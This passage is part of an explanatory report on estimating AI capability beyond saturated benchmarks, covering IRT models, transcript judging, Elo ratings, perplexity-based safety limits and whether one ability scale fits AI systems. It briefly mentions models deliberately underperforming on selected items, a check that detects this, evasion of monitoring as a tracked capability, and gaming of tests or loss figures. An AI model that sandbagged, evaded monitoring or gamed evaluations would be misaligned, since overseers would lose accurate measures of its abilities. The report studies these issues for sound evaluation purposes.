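Ten of the twelve examinees also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two measures had a rank correlation of +0.76 and an ordinary correlation of +0.87 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.97). Models that were better at these sequences therefore tended to have greater broad ability, across a wide range from about 77 bits for the weakest of the ten to 160 for the strongest.

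It shows much less about differences among the strongest examinees. The top six are within about 27 bits of one another, while individual models' abilities differ by up to 26 bits from what their ECI scores predict. Most of the agreement could therefore come from the gap between strong and weak models. Researchers could check the upper end by testing whether systems that do better on the hardest sequences later do better on other difficult work, much as the SMPY studies compared early SAT scores with adult achievements.

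The relationship could also weaken if developers trained for the test. Fresh sequences prevent a system from memorising answers, but the code is public, so a developer could generate unlimited practice material. A system might then gain many bits by learning to spot digit sums and reversed words without getting better at anything else. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test covers only sequences, mostly from English-speaking and Western culture, and suggests extending the method to interactive tasks such as small games.

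## Evidence beyond right and wrong answers

Most of the methods so far use only whether each answer is right or wrong. A perfect exam paper also contains the pupil's working, and a computer-based test can record how long each answer took. An AI system leaves a transcript of its work and sometimes a probability for each possible answer. Two examinees with perfect scores can differ in all these ways, so an examiner may be able to rank them without asking another question. The examiner would still have to show that the differences reflect ability, which is difficult.

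### Partial credit

Partial credit gives marks for part of an answer. In the model that Geoff Masters published in 1982, an item worth several marks has a series of steps, each with its own difficulty δ. The probability of getting exactly x marks is proportional to

exp[(θ − δ₁) + (θ − δ₂) + … + (θ − δₓ)]

and the corresponding term for zero marks is 1. With only one step, this is the Rasch model.

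Ordinary partial credit does not raise a test's ceiling, because it mostly distinguishes between wrong answers. A pupil who sets up the right equation and then makes an arithmetic error gets one mark instead of none, but a pupil with every answer right gets full marks with or without partial credit. To separate pupils at the top, the examiner has to give marks for something beyond the correct answer, such as a proof.

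Suppose each of the 50 easy items gives one mark for the answer (step difficulty 0) and a second for proving it (step difficulty 3). A pupil at θ = 3 gets at least one mark on 98% of items but both on only 49%. Adding the second mark cuts the standard error at that level from 0.67 logits to 0.26, and at θ = 4 from 1.06 to 0.31. The examiner has in effect set a harder test using the same questions, and still needs pupils who sometimes fail the second step to estimate that step's difficulty. An evaluator could similarly extend a saturated coding benchmark by also checking how fast each correct program runs.

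### Response times

Wim van der Linden's 2007 model describes the time T that a pupil takes on an item as

ln T = β − τ + e

where β is the amount of work the item needs, τ is the pupil's speed and e is random variation. If an item typically takes 60 seconds, a pupil with a speed of 0.5 typically takes about 36.

The main objection to using time as a measure of ability is that speed and ability are different things. A pupil can work faster by accepting more mistakes, and a very able pupil may check every answer on a test that gives no credit for speed. The model therefore treats speed and ability separately, and response times affect the ability estimate only through the correlation between the two among pupils in general.

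Suppose the correlation between speed and ability is 0.5, and two pupils get all 50 easy items right, one working a standard deviation faster than average and the other a standard deviation slower. With the usual prior, the most probable ability is 2.75 for the faster pupil and 2.46 for the slower one. If the correlation were −0.5, the slower pupil would get the higher estimate. Either sign is plausible, because able pupils often finish routine questions quickly but may spend longer on hard problems that others abandon. The analyst therefore can't apply a correlation from one kind of test to another.

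An AI system's response time also depends on its hardware and on how much reasoning its developer or user allows. Counting tokens instead of seconds removes the effect of the hardware but not of the reasoning setting.

### Transcripts of correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether the way a system reaches its correct answers can predict how well it would do on harder questions. Nobody could check this prediction on a truly saturated benchmark, so the researchers simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks.

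They grouped models by the half-year of their release. To estimate the abilities of each half-year's eight target models, they used seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly, and the remaining items formed a harder set. The prediction methods used only transcripts of correct answers to up to 100 saturated items of varied difficulty. The main results cover 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, all with downloadable weights and visible reasoning.

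The "true ability" that the methods had to predict was itself an IRT estimate. The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model with a guessing floor to all the models' results, fixed the item parameters, and then estimated each model's ability from the harder set alone. True ability therefore means performance on harder questions that already existed and whose difficulty other models' answers had helped to establish. The study can show whether transcripts are a substitute for a harder test, but not whether they would work for a system that finds every available question too easy.

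The researchers compared four methods. The first used simple features of a transcript, such as its length and prose style. The second used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. In the third, absolute scoring, a language model graded each transcript separately. In the fourth, pairwise judging, a language model read two correct solutions to the same task and picked the one it judged to be from the more capable model. It did this in both orders, since judges can favour whichever text comes first. The researchers used comparisons between reference models to relate the judge's preferences to known differences in ability, then used comparisons with a target model to place that model on the scale.

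The baseline gave every target the average ability of the reference models, because perfect scores don't distinguish one target from another. The table shows each method's mean squared error, in squared units of θ.

| Domain | Baseline | Transcript features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
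| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four together | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had the lowest error in every domain. Its overall error of 0.26 means its predictions were typically off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. It was the only method that did significantly better than the baseline across the four domains combined, on a test that also accounted for each prediction's uncertainty. Within single domains, its advantage on that test was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

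The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that models don't improve from one half-year to the next. The paper's ability estimates for coding models suggest that average progress accounts for over three-quarters of the baseline's error in that domain. Forecasting average progress correctly would have cut the error from 2.14 to roughly 0.5. Pairwise judging still did better, with an error of 0.14, so the transcripts contained information about individual models, though less than the comparison with the baseline implies.

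Much of that information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the judge, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science, though these tests used fewer items than the main comparison. Hiding tool use, such as commands and their output, increased the error in cybersecurity but not in coding. This is a practical problem because the companies with the strongest systems usually keep the reasoning private. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tried on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

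Its error also didn't grow noticeably when a target was further above the best reference model, while the other methods became less accurate. This is encouraging for measuring ability above a ceiling, but the targets were only half a year newer than the reference models.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using reference models from late 2024, it placed five reasoning models from early 2025 between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low in mathematics. The mean squared error for those five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, so the judge's unfamiliarity with long transcripts explains at most part of it. In tests on earlier periods, pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of the ten combinations of period and domain for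 mathematics and science. An analyst could not recognise such a failure at the time, because the harder questions that revealed it here would not yet exist.

Judging systems by their transcripts also gives developers a new target to train for. A developer could raise a system's estimated ability by training it to write solutions that look like those of a stronger system, even if the training didn't help it solve more problems.

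### Elo ratings and unbeaten players

Chess players have used comparisons between pairs to measure ability for much longer. In Arpad Elo's rating system, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R is a player's rating and a draw counts as half a point. Since 10^(x/400) equals exp(x/173.7), dividing the ratings by 173.7 gives

E = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

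which is the Rasch model with an opponent's ability in place of an item's difficulty. One logit is about 174 rating points, and a player with that lead can expect to score 73%.

A player who wins every game has no finite maximum likelihood rating, for the same reason as a pupil with full marks. Rating systems avoid the problem with a rule, usually one that starts from a provisional rating and adds K × (actual score − expected score) after each game, where K is a fixed number. If K is 20, a player who starts at 1500 and beats only opponents rated 1500 reaches about 1900 after 100 wins and about 2320 after 1,000. The extra 420 points reflect the number of games, just as Warm's estimate for a perfect score reflects the length of the test.

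One advantage of head-to-head contests over a fixed test is that the opposition improves. The strongest player's rating is finite as long as someone wins or draws against that player. This is how chess programs can have ratings above 3,600 on public lists, although the highest rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

Chess ratings above the human range rest almost entirely on games between engines. Compilers of engine rating lists set the general level by convention or from old games against people, and newer engines got their ratings by playing earlier ones. Errors can build up along this chain, as they can when tests are linked across school grades. The rating formula predicts that a player rated 2880 would score about 1.6% against an engine rated 3600, or roughly three draws in 100 games, but there are too few serious games of this kind to check the prediction.

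A contest can also have a ceiling. Two chess engines that make almost no mistakes draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, so testers often start them from positions that favour one side.

Some websites rate language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers, then fitting the same kind of formula used for chess ratings. Unlike the result of a chess game, which the rules determine, a vote depends on what the voter can see. If both answers are correct, or both are too advanced for the voter to check, the vote may depend on tone and layout. The ratings can still separate the systems in these cases, but the differences no longer measure ability.

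### Probabilities instead of choices

Some language models report a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability of the correct option as a fractional score in the two-parameter model. A language model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.95 scores 0.95 on that question. Those that give only their choice score 0 or 1, and a single fit puts both kinds of language model on one scale.

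Fractional scores give a finite ability estimate for a system that picks every right answer. Suppose two systems answer all 50 easy items correctly, so right-or-wrong marking would give both a perfect score. If one gives the right answers an average probability of 0.95 and the other 0.99, their fractional totals are 47.5 and 49.5, and their estimated abilities are 2.9 and 4.6 logits.

The second system may only be more confident, though. Language models have a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens their probabilities without changing which option is most probable. On a question with two options, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.997. The estimated ability also doubles, from 2.9 to 5.9, although the system gives the same answers. A developer's training choices can have a similar effect, so the probabilities are comparable only between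 systems whose confidence matches their accuracy equally well.

Takayama and Shimizu's method assumes that the probability a model assigns to the right option equals, on average, its chance of answering correctly on a test scored right or wrong. When they combined probabilities from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from another, both for the MMLU knowledge test, estimated ability differed systematically between the two sources. They warn that the assumption may not hold for reasoning models, which answer only after a long chain of text and so have no single probability that covers the whole process. Some companies also don't release probabilities. The method is therefore hardest to apply to the strongest systems, which are mostly closed reasoning models and are the most affected by a test's ceiling.

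### Prediction loss

Developers of language models have another continuous score, called loss, that requires no test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p on text it hasn't seen, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

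Loss has no maximum score at which models cluster, so a stronger model can still predict text better than weaker models that already predict it well. The text's own unpredictability sets a lower limit on loss, but nobody knows exactly what that limit is.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that AI companies use this measure to set shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most advances in AI use the intelligence that comes from training better predictors, and he publishes OpenAI's own measurements. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

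Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's proposal ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't give a value for that limit or name anyone to enforce it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

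Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures behind this objection, including capability scores from AECI, an index that Anthropic uses.

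| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their capability scores differ by 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. (The table gives no losses for the Claude models because each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.)

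Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to manipulate, because a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished system is just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished system's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

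The first objection rules out basing limits on loss alone, but OpenAI hadn't proposed that. As Kaplan acknowledges, Pachocki suggested using loss together with other measurements. The figures still show that loss can't be used to estimate the ability of finished systems unless they have had similar training after pretraining.

Comparing losses needs care even within one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI may not have adjusted its figures for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well, the loss per token rises by 11%, from 0.904 to about 1.004. This increase is several times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Measuring loss per character would remove this effect,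 but not the effect of using different text.

Loss and capability scores also imply different rates of progress. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although benchmark scores rose a great deal in that time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

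The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes METR's hypothesis about why, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If it's right, a system with lower loss may gain less from long reasoning than an older system did, and its benchmark scores would rise less than its loss suggests.

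In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much recent progress is not reflected in loss. Among open weight reasoning models, the ECI score at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the score of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. A limit on perplexity would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, if the same relation holds for the leading closed systems. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a limit led companies to put more effort into later training. Because of the same trend, an analyst who used older models to convert loss into ability would underestimate each new generation.

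## Whether one ability scale fits AI systems

Most of the methods so far place an AI system on an ability scale in the same way that an examiner places a pupil. Item response theory justifies this for pupils with an argument that has five premises:

1. One dimension, ability, orders the examinees.
2. Each item works the same way for every examinee.
3. Given ability, answers to different items are independent, and so are the examinees.
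4. The sample that calibrates the items is large and varied enough.
5. Testing conditions stay the same, and examinees try their best.

If all of these assumptions hold, an analyst can use answers to one set of items to predict performance on another, which is what measuring above a ceiling requires. None holds exactly, even for pupils. With AI systems, it matters how badly each fails and whether the resulting error gets worse beyond the level where a system still makes mistakes.

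### One dimension of ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g. In 1927 Charles Spearman proposed that g matters less among more able people, so their scores on different tests correlate less. If so, a single ability score describes strong examinees less well than weak ones.

*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* gives an example from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, split into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning. The first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation) accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Splitting the children by spatial or numerical ability gave gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points in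 the same direction.

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found support for the law. The effect seems to be weak, though. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the studies in one meta-analysis confirmed it directly. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found differences in the expected direction among British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, but most were not significant after age 7.

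Some of the effect may also be an artefact. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test-takers whose scores suffered to varying degrees from something like illness or low motivation, and these disturbances were enough to produce the effect. A test-taker who is ill does worse on every test, which makes the tests correlate more strongly among low scorers.

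Newer studies avoid splitting the sample. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes a method that predicts each test score from g and g squared. A negative coefficient on the squared term means that each increase in g adds less to the score. An analyst could try this on AI systems, but a ceiling also makes scores level off. Saturated benchmarks would therefore give a negative coefficient even if abilities did not become less correlated at higher g.

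Early studies of language models disagree less than they seem to about how many dimensions are needed to describe the models' abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor across 591 models. These findings are more compatible because the three factors overlap. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

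Later data show a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index captured about half the variation and weighted every benchmark positively.

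Much of this agreement comes from comparing old systems with new ones. Epoch AI's newsletter reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's website reverses the two figures.) According to the newsletter, a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

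Suppose, for example, that each benchmark measures general ability plus an unrelated skill of its own, and that the skill has a standard deviation of 1. Among systems from several years, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 2, two benchmarks correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among this year's leading systems, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same two benchmarks correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A single ability scale can therefore describe progress over several years well and still be a poor guide to which of two current leaders is stronger.

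The second component of Epoch AI's data may reflect how the leading models differ from one another. It gives positive weights to benchmarks of practical computer work, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models at one end were all versions of Claude, while the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component was only borderline significant compared with random data, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores before the analysis.

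Even so, a weak second component could matter a good deal near the top of the scale. FrontierMath Tier 4 is among the few benchmarks that still separate the strongest systems, and it measures one side of this contrast. A system trained mainly for practical work might therefore look weaker than it would if the hardest available benchmark were a practical one. Similarly, among gifted pupils who were all in the top 1%, mathematical, verbal and spatial scores helped to predict their later fields.

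Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The distinction affects how far a result above a test's ceiling can be generalized. In a deep world, a result on one very hard benchmark would help a lot in predicting performance on other hard tasks, while in a contingent world it would help little with any task the developer had neglected.

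The general factor also depends on which benchmarks an analyst includes. For the eight safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models and three accounted for 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so two of the benchmarks correlated negatively with a third (−0.67 and −0.77), and a single safety score could not increase with all three.

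### Items that work alike for every system

Measurement invariance means that examinees of equal ability have the same chance on an item, whatever group they belong to:

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF). A difference in success rates alone isn't DIF, because one group may be more able. To check for DIF, an analyst puts both groups on one scale using anchor items that seem to work alike in each, then looks for other items that are harder for one group than its ability would predict. Benbow and Wolins looked for DIF between young SAT takers and older ones.

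The method cannot detect an advantage that is the same on every item. If every item on a test is 2 logits easier for one group, no choice of anchor items will reveal this, and the group will appear 2 logits more able than it is.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether items stay equally difficult when translated. They gave just over 100 language models a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven. For each language, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty changed least as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the other mathematics items and 31.8% of the other knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge test, at 69%. The average shift was 1.14 logits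 for mathematics and 1.50 for knowledge.

Discrimination was even less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings of items), difficulty scored 0.53 for the mathematics problems under the two-parameter model, and discrimination scored 0.19. All the AI systems tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so items may behave differently for the leading systems.

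Shifts like these partly cancel out over a long test. If they are random, an average size of 1.14 logits implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. The average difficulty would then be off by about 0.09 logits over 250 items, but by about 0.45 over ten. A nearly saturated test behaves like a short one, because most of the information about a strong system's ability comes from the few items it might fail. A failure of invariance that is harmless in the middle of the scale can therefore distort ability estimates at the top.

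Which items are easy also varies from model to model. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51%, so a Rasch model would treat them as nearly equal in ability, though probably neither can do the task.

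Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's total score came from a tendency to do well on items with particular answers. A small model derived from Phi-3 and a much larger DeepSeek model had total scores only 14 items apart, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. Removing the estimated effect of this tendency moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

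These were extreme cases, and the median model moved 61 places. The adjusted ranking also may not be better. In a separate test of 17 models, adjusting for answer labels made the ranking agree less well with one based on the text of the answers (a correlation of 0.88 instead of 0.98). A system can't get a perfect score by always answering "Yes", so this bias fades near the ceiling. It can still affect estimated item difficulty, because weaker models supply most of the calibration data.

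Training on test items is a more serious failure of invariance because it can produce a perfect score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those that trained on the site. Their scores are stable and pass every internal check, but the models have memorised solutions and may not be able to code.

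A system that has seen only some of a test's items beforehand can be detected because it succeeds on hard items and fails easier ones. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked 4,272 models with a method that gives little weight to items unrelated to overall ability. Some models that owed their high average scores to unusual successes on such items ranked lower than they did by average score. A system that has memorised the whole test has the same perfect record as a very able system, and only new items can distinguish the two.

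### Independent answers and independent examinees

An item response model multiplies the probabilities of a system's answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent at a given level of ability. Five questions about one passage break this assumption, because an examinee who misreads the passage may get all five wrong. AI systems satisfy the assumption better than pupils do in one respect, because an evaluator can ask each question in a fresh session, where neither tiredness nor an earlier question affects the answer.

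Many benchmarks, however, contain groups of similar items. If items come in groups of m, and leftover errors within a group correlate at r, then n items are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 500 items in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 179 items, and the true standard error is 1.7 times the one the model reports.

The same formula applies to the examinees. Language models come in families that share training data, methods and often an earlier model whose parameters the developer adapted. If 100 models come from ten families of ten and their errors on an item correlate at 0.5 within a family, they provide about as much information about that item's difficulty as 18 independent models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model again doesn't help, because repeated queries reduce the noise in its answers but add no new examinee.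 Pupils in the same class also resemble one another, but a school test can draw on thousands of classes.

Shared ancestry causes the largest errors at the hard end of a test. In the earlier example, ten systems at θ = 4 all failed an item, and the lower bound of about 5 on its difficulty assumed that the failures were independent. If the ten systems are versions of three designs, and versions of one design always succeed or fail together, the lower bound falls to about 3.5. If they all share one design, it falls to about 1.1. An item may look extremely hard only because the whole family shares a weakness, and a system with a different background might solve it easily.

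Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make a broader criticism of borrowing test theory from human examinees. The theory treats errors as random noise around ability, but a language model's errors change systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Jo and Wilson write the score on an item as

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + noise

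Asking an AI system the same question many times averages out the random variation in its answers, but not the effect of the question's wording. An evaluator can average out that effect by sampling many natural phrasings, but most benchmarks have only one phrasing per question.

### A large and varied sample

Examiners usually calibrate a major school test on thousands of pupils, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have many items and few examinees. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether the usual estimation tools work on such data. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three IRT models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 combinations of conditions.

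The results showed that classical methods were sometimes impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could run, but they could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The abilities of AI systems often aren't normally distributed, because they cluster around a few designs and generations.

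The number of AI models needed for accurate estimates depends on the data and the method. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) ran simulations with between 2 and 128 test-takers. A Rasch model fitted to right-or-wrong answers needed at least 64 test-takers to become about as accurate as a method that used the probability of each answer. The two-parameter model needed 128 to come close.

Using real data, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, chose the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked those items in the other. On two benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination, so most of it had been luck. Adding a prior that discouraged extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A prior is a sensible remedy, but the estimate depends more on it for items that few models can answer.

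The range of the systems' abilities matters as much as the number of systems. Suppose 100 independent systems, with a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, take a test that follows the Rasch model. Even if the analyst knew every system's ability exactly, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be about 0.22 logits for an item of difficulty 0 and about 0.62 for one of difficulty 4, which only about three of the systems would answer correctly. To measure the harder item as precisely as the easier one, the analyst would need nearly 800 systems drawn from the same distribution, or far fewer with abilities near 4, which may not exist yet.

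Missing results are another problem because a developer may leave out a benchmark on which its system did badly, and an analysis that treats the missing score as random will then overestimate the system's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that when data are systematically incomplete, the analyst needs a method that accounts for why scores are missing.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models on 858 questions from six benchmarks and estimated several separate abilities, including quantitative reasoning and resistance to common misconceptions. Even with this many models, the intervals around the best models' ability estimates were too wide to rank those models decisively. Adding models makes the estimates of question difficulty more precise, but the precision of each model's ability estimate still depends on how many informative questions it answers.

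### Fixed conditions and full effort

In a school exam, every pupil gets the same time and may use the same aids. For an AI system, the test conditions include the prompt, the tools, how much it may reason, and any software that manages its attempts. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

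If all the items were equally difficult, the lower score would put the system 0.9 logits above them, while the perfect score would have no finite estimate. Under Epoch AI's rule of counting 100% as 99.9%, the two setups would be about 6 logits apart, mostly because of the rule. An analyst can reasonably treat the model in each setup as a separate examinee. Combining results from different setups on different benchmarks is harder to justify, because the estimate then describes a system that nobody has tested. Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness used each model's best score on each benchmark across reasoning settings, which can combine setups in this way.

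Minor changes to a question's format can also change a model's answer. Luo and colleagues gave 18 models multiple-choice questions, then reassigned the letters labelling the options without changing the options' wording or order. When the models answered by letter, they chose the same option only 57% of the time. The models ranged in size from very small to 32 billion parameters, and stronger systems may be more consistent.

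A system might also underperform deliberately. A check for improbable answer patterns by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught at least 80% of cases in which instructions made a model change its behaviour on selected items, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

### Errors that grow above the ceiling

The main defence of a single scale is that it can be useful without being exactly right. Even if a test measures a mixture of abilities, one number can summarise the results well as long as the mixture stays the same. Small biases in individual items also tend to cancel out in the total score.

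Model rankings often change little when a test uses fewer items. Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model to choose the most informative half of the items in each language, then ranked models they had not used to choose the items. The median correlation with the ranking from the full test was 0.97 for mathematics and 1.00 for general knowledge. When they used items chosen in one language to predict rankings in another, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.88, respectively.

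Zheng and Yang (2026) tested the defence more directly in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* On five benchmarks, they looked for items that favoured particular model families, such as Qwen or Llama, after allowing for differences in ability. They then rescored models on the half of the items that showed the least favouritism, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty. They selected the items using models from one set of owners and ranked models from another, to avoid choosing items that suited the models being ranked.

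The new rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the old ones, and at most 4.2% of all comparisons between families changed direction. But among pairs within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed places on four of the benchmarks. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than when Zheng and Yang chose the same number of items at random. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two methods gave about the same result. The changes among close pairs weaken the defence for saturated benchmarks, where the leading systems are nearly always within about a point of each other. They don't show that the original tests favoured one developer, because no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

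Among these failures, random shifts in item difficulty, groups of similar items and awkward wordings make an estimate less certain than the psychometric model indicates. They don't push it steadily in one direction as ability rises. An analyst can reduce their effect with more items and more varied phrasings, or allow for it with a wider interval.

Other errors grow with the distance between a system's ability and an item's difficulty. If an item's true discrimination is 1 but the analyst uses 0.8, the estimated distance is 25% too large. The error is 0.25 logits for a system 1 logit above the item and a full logit for a system 4 logits above it. Discrimination was the least stable item property in the study of translated tests, and it's also one of the hardest to estimate from a small sample.

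A change in the mixture of abilities can be worse because it may go undetected. Suppose an old benchmark measures mathematics and practical work equally, while a harder one measures only mathematics. A developer's next system is 4 logits better at mathematics and no better at practical work. The new benchmark shows a gain of 4 logits, but the system has gained only 2 on the mixture that the old benchmark measured. If the system still makes a fair number of mistakes on the old benchmark, the analyst can see that the two results disagree. Once it scores close to 100% there, the analyst can't see the disagreement and may report twice the true distance above the ceiling.

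Analysts can check for this problem using past systems, much as Hujar used an artificial ceiling to check a correction for pupils. They could estimate how far each formerly leading system was above an old benchmark's ceiling twice, once using only hard mathematics benchmarks and once using only hard practical ones. If the two estimates grew further apart as systems became stronger, analysts would need to report them separately.

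## Whether distance above the ceiling has a unit

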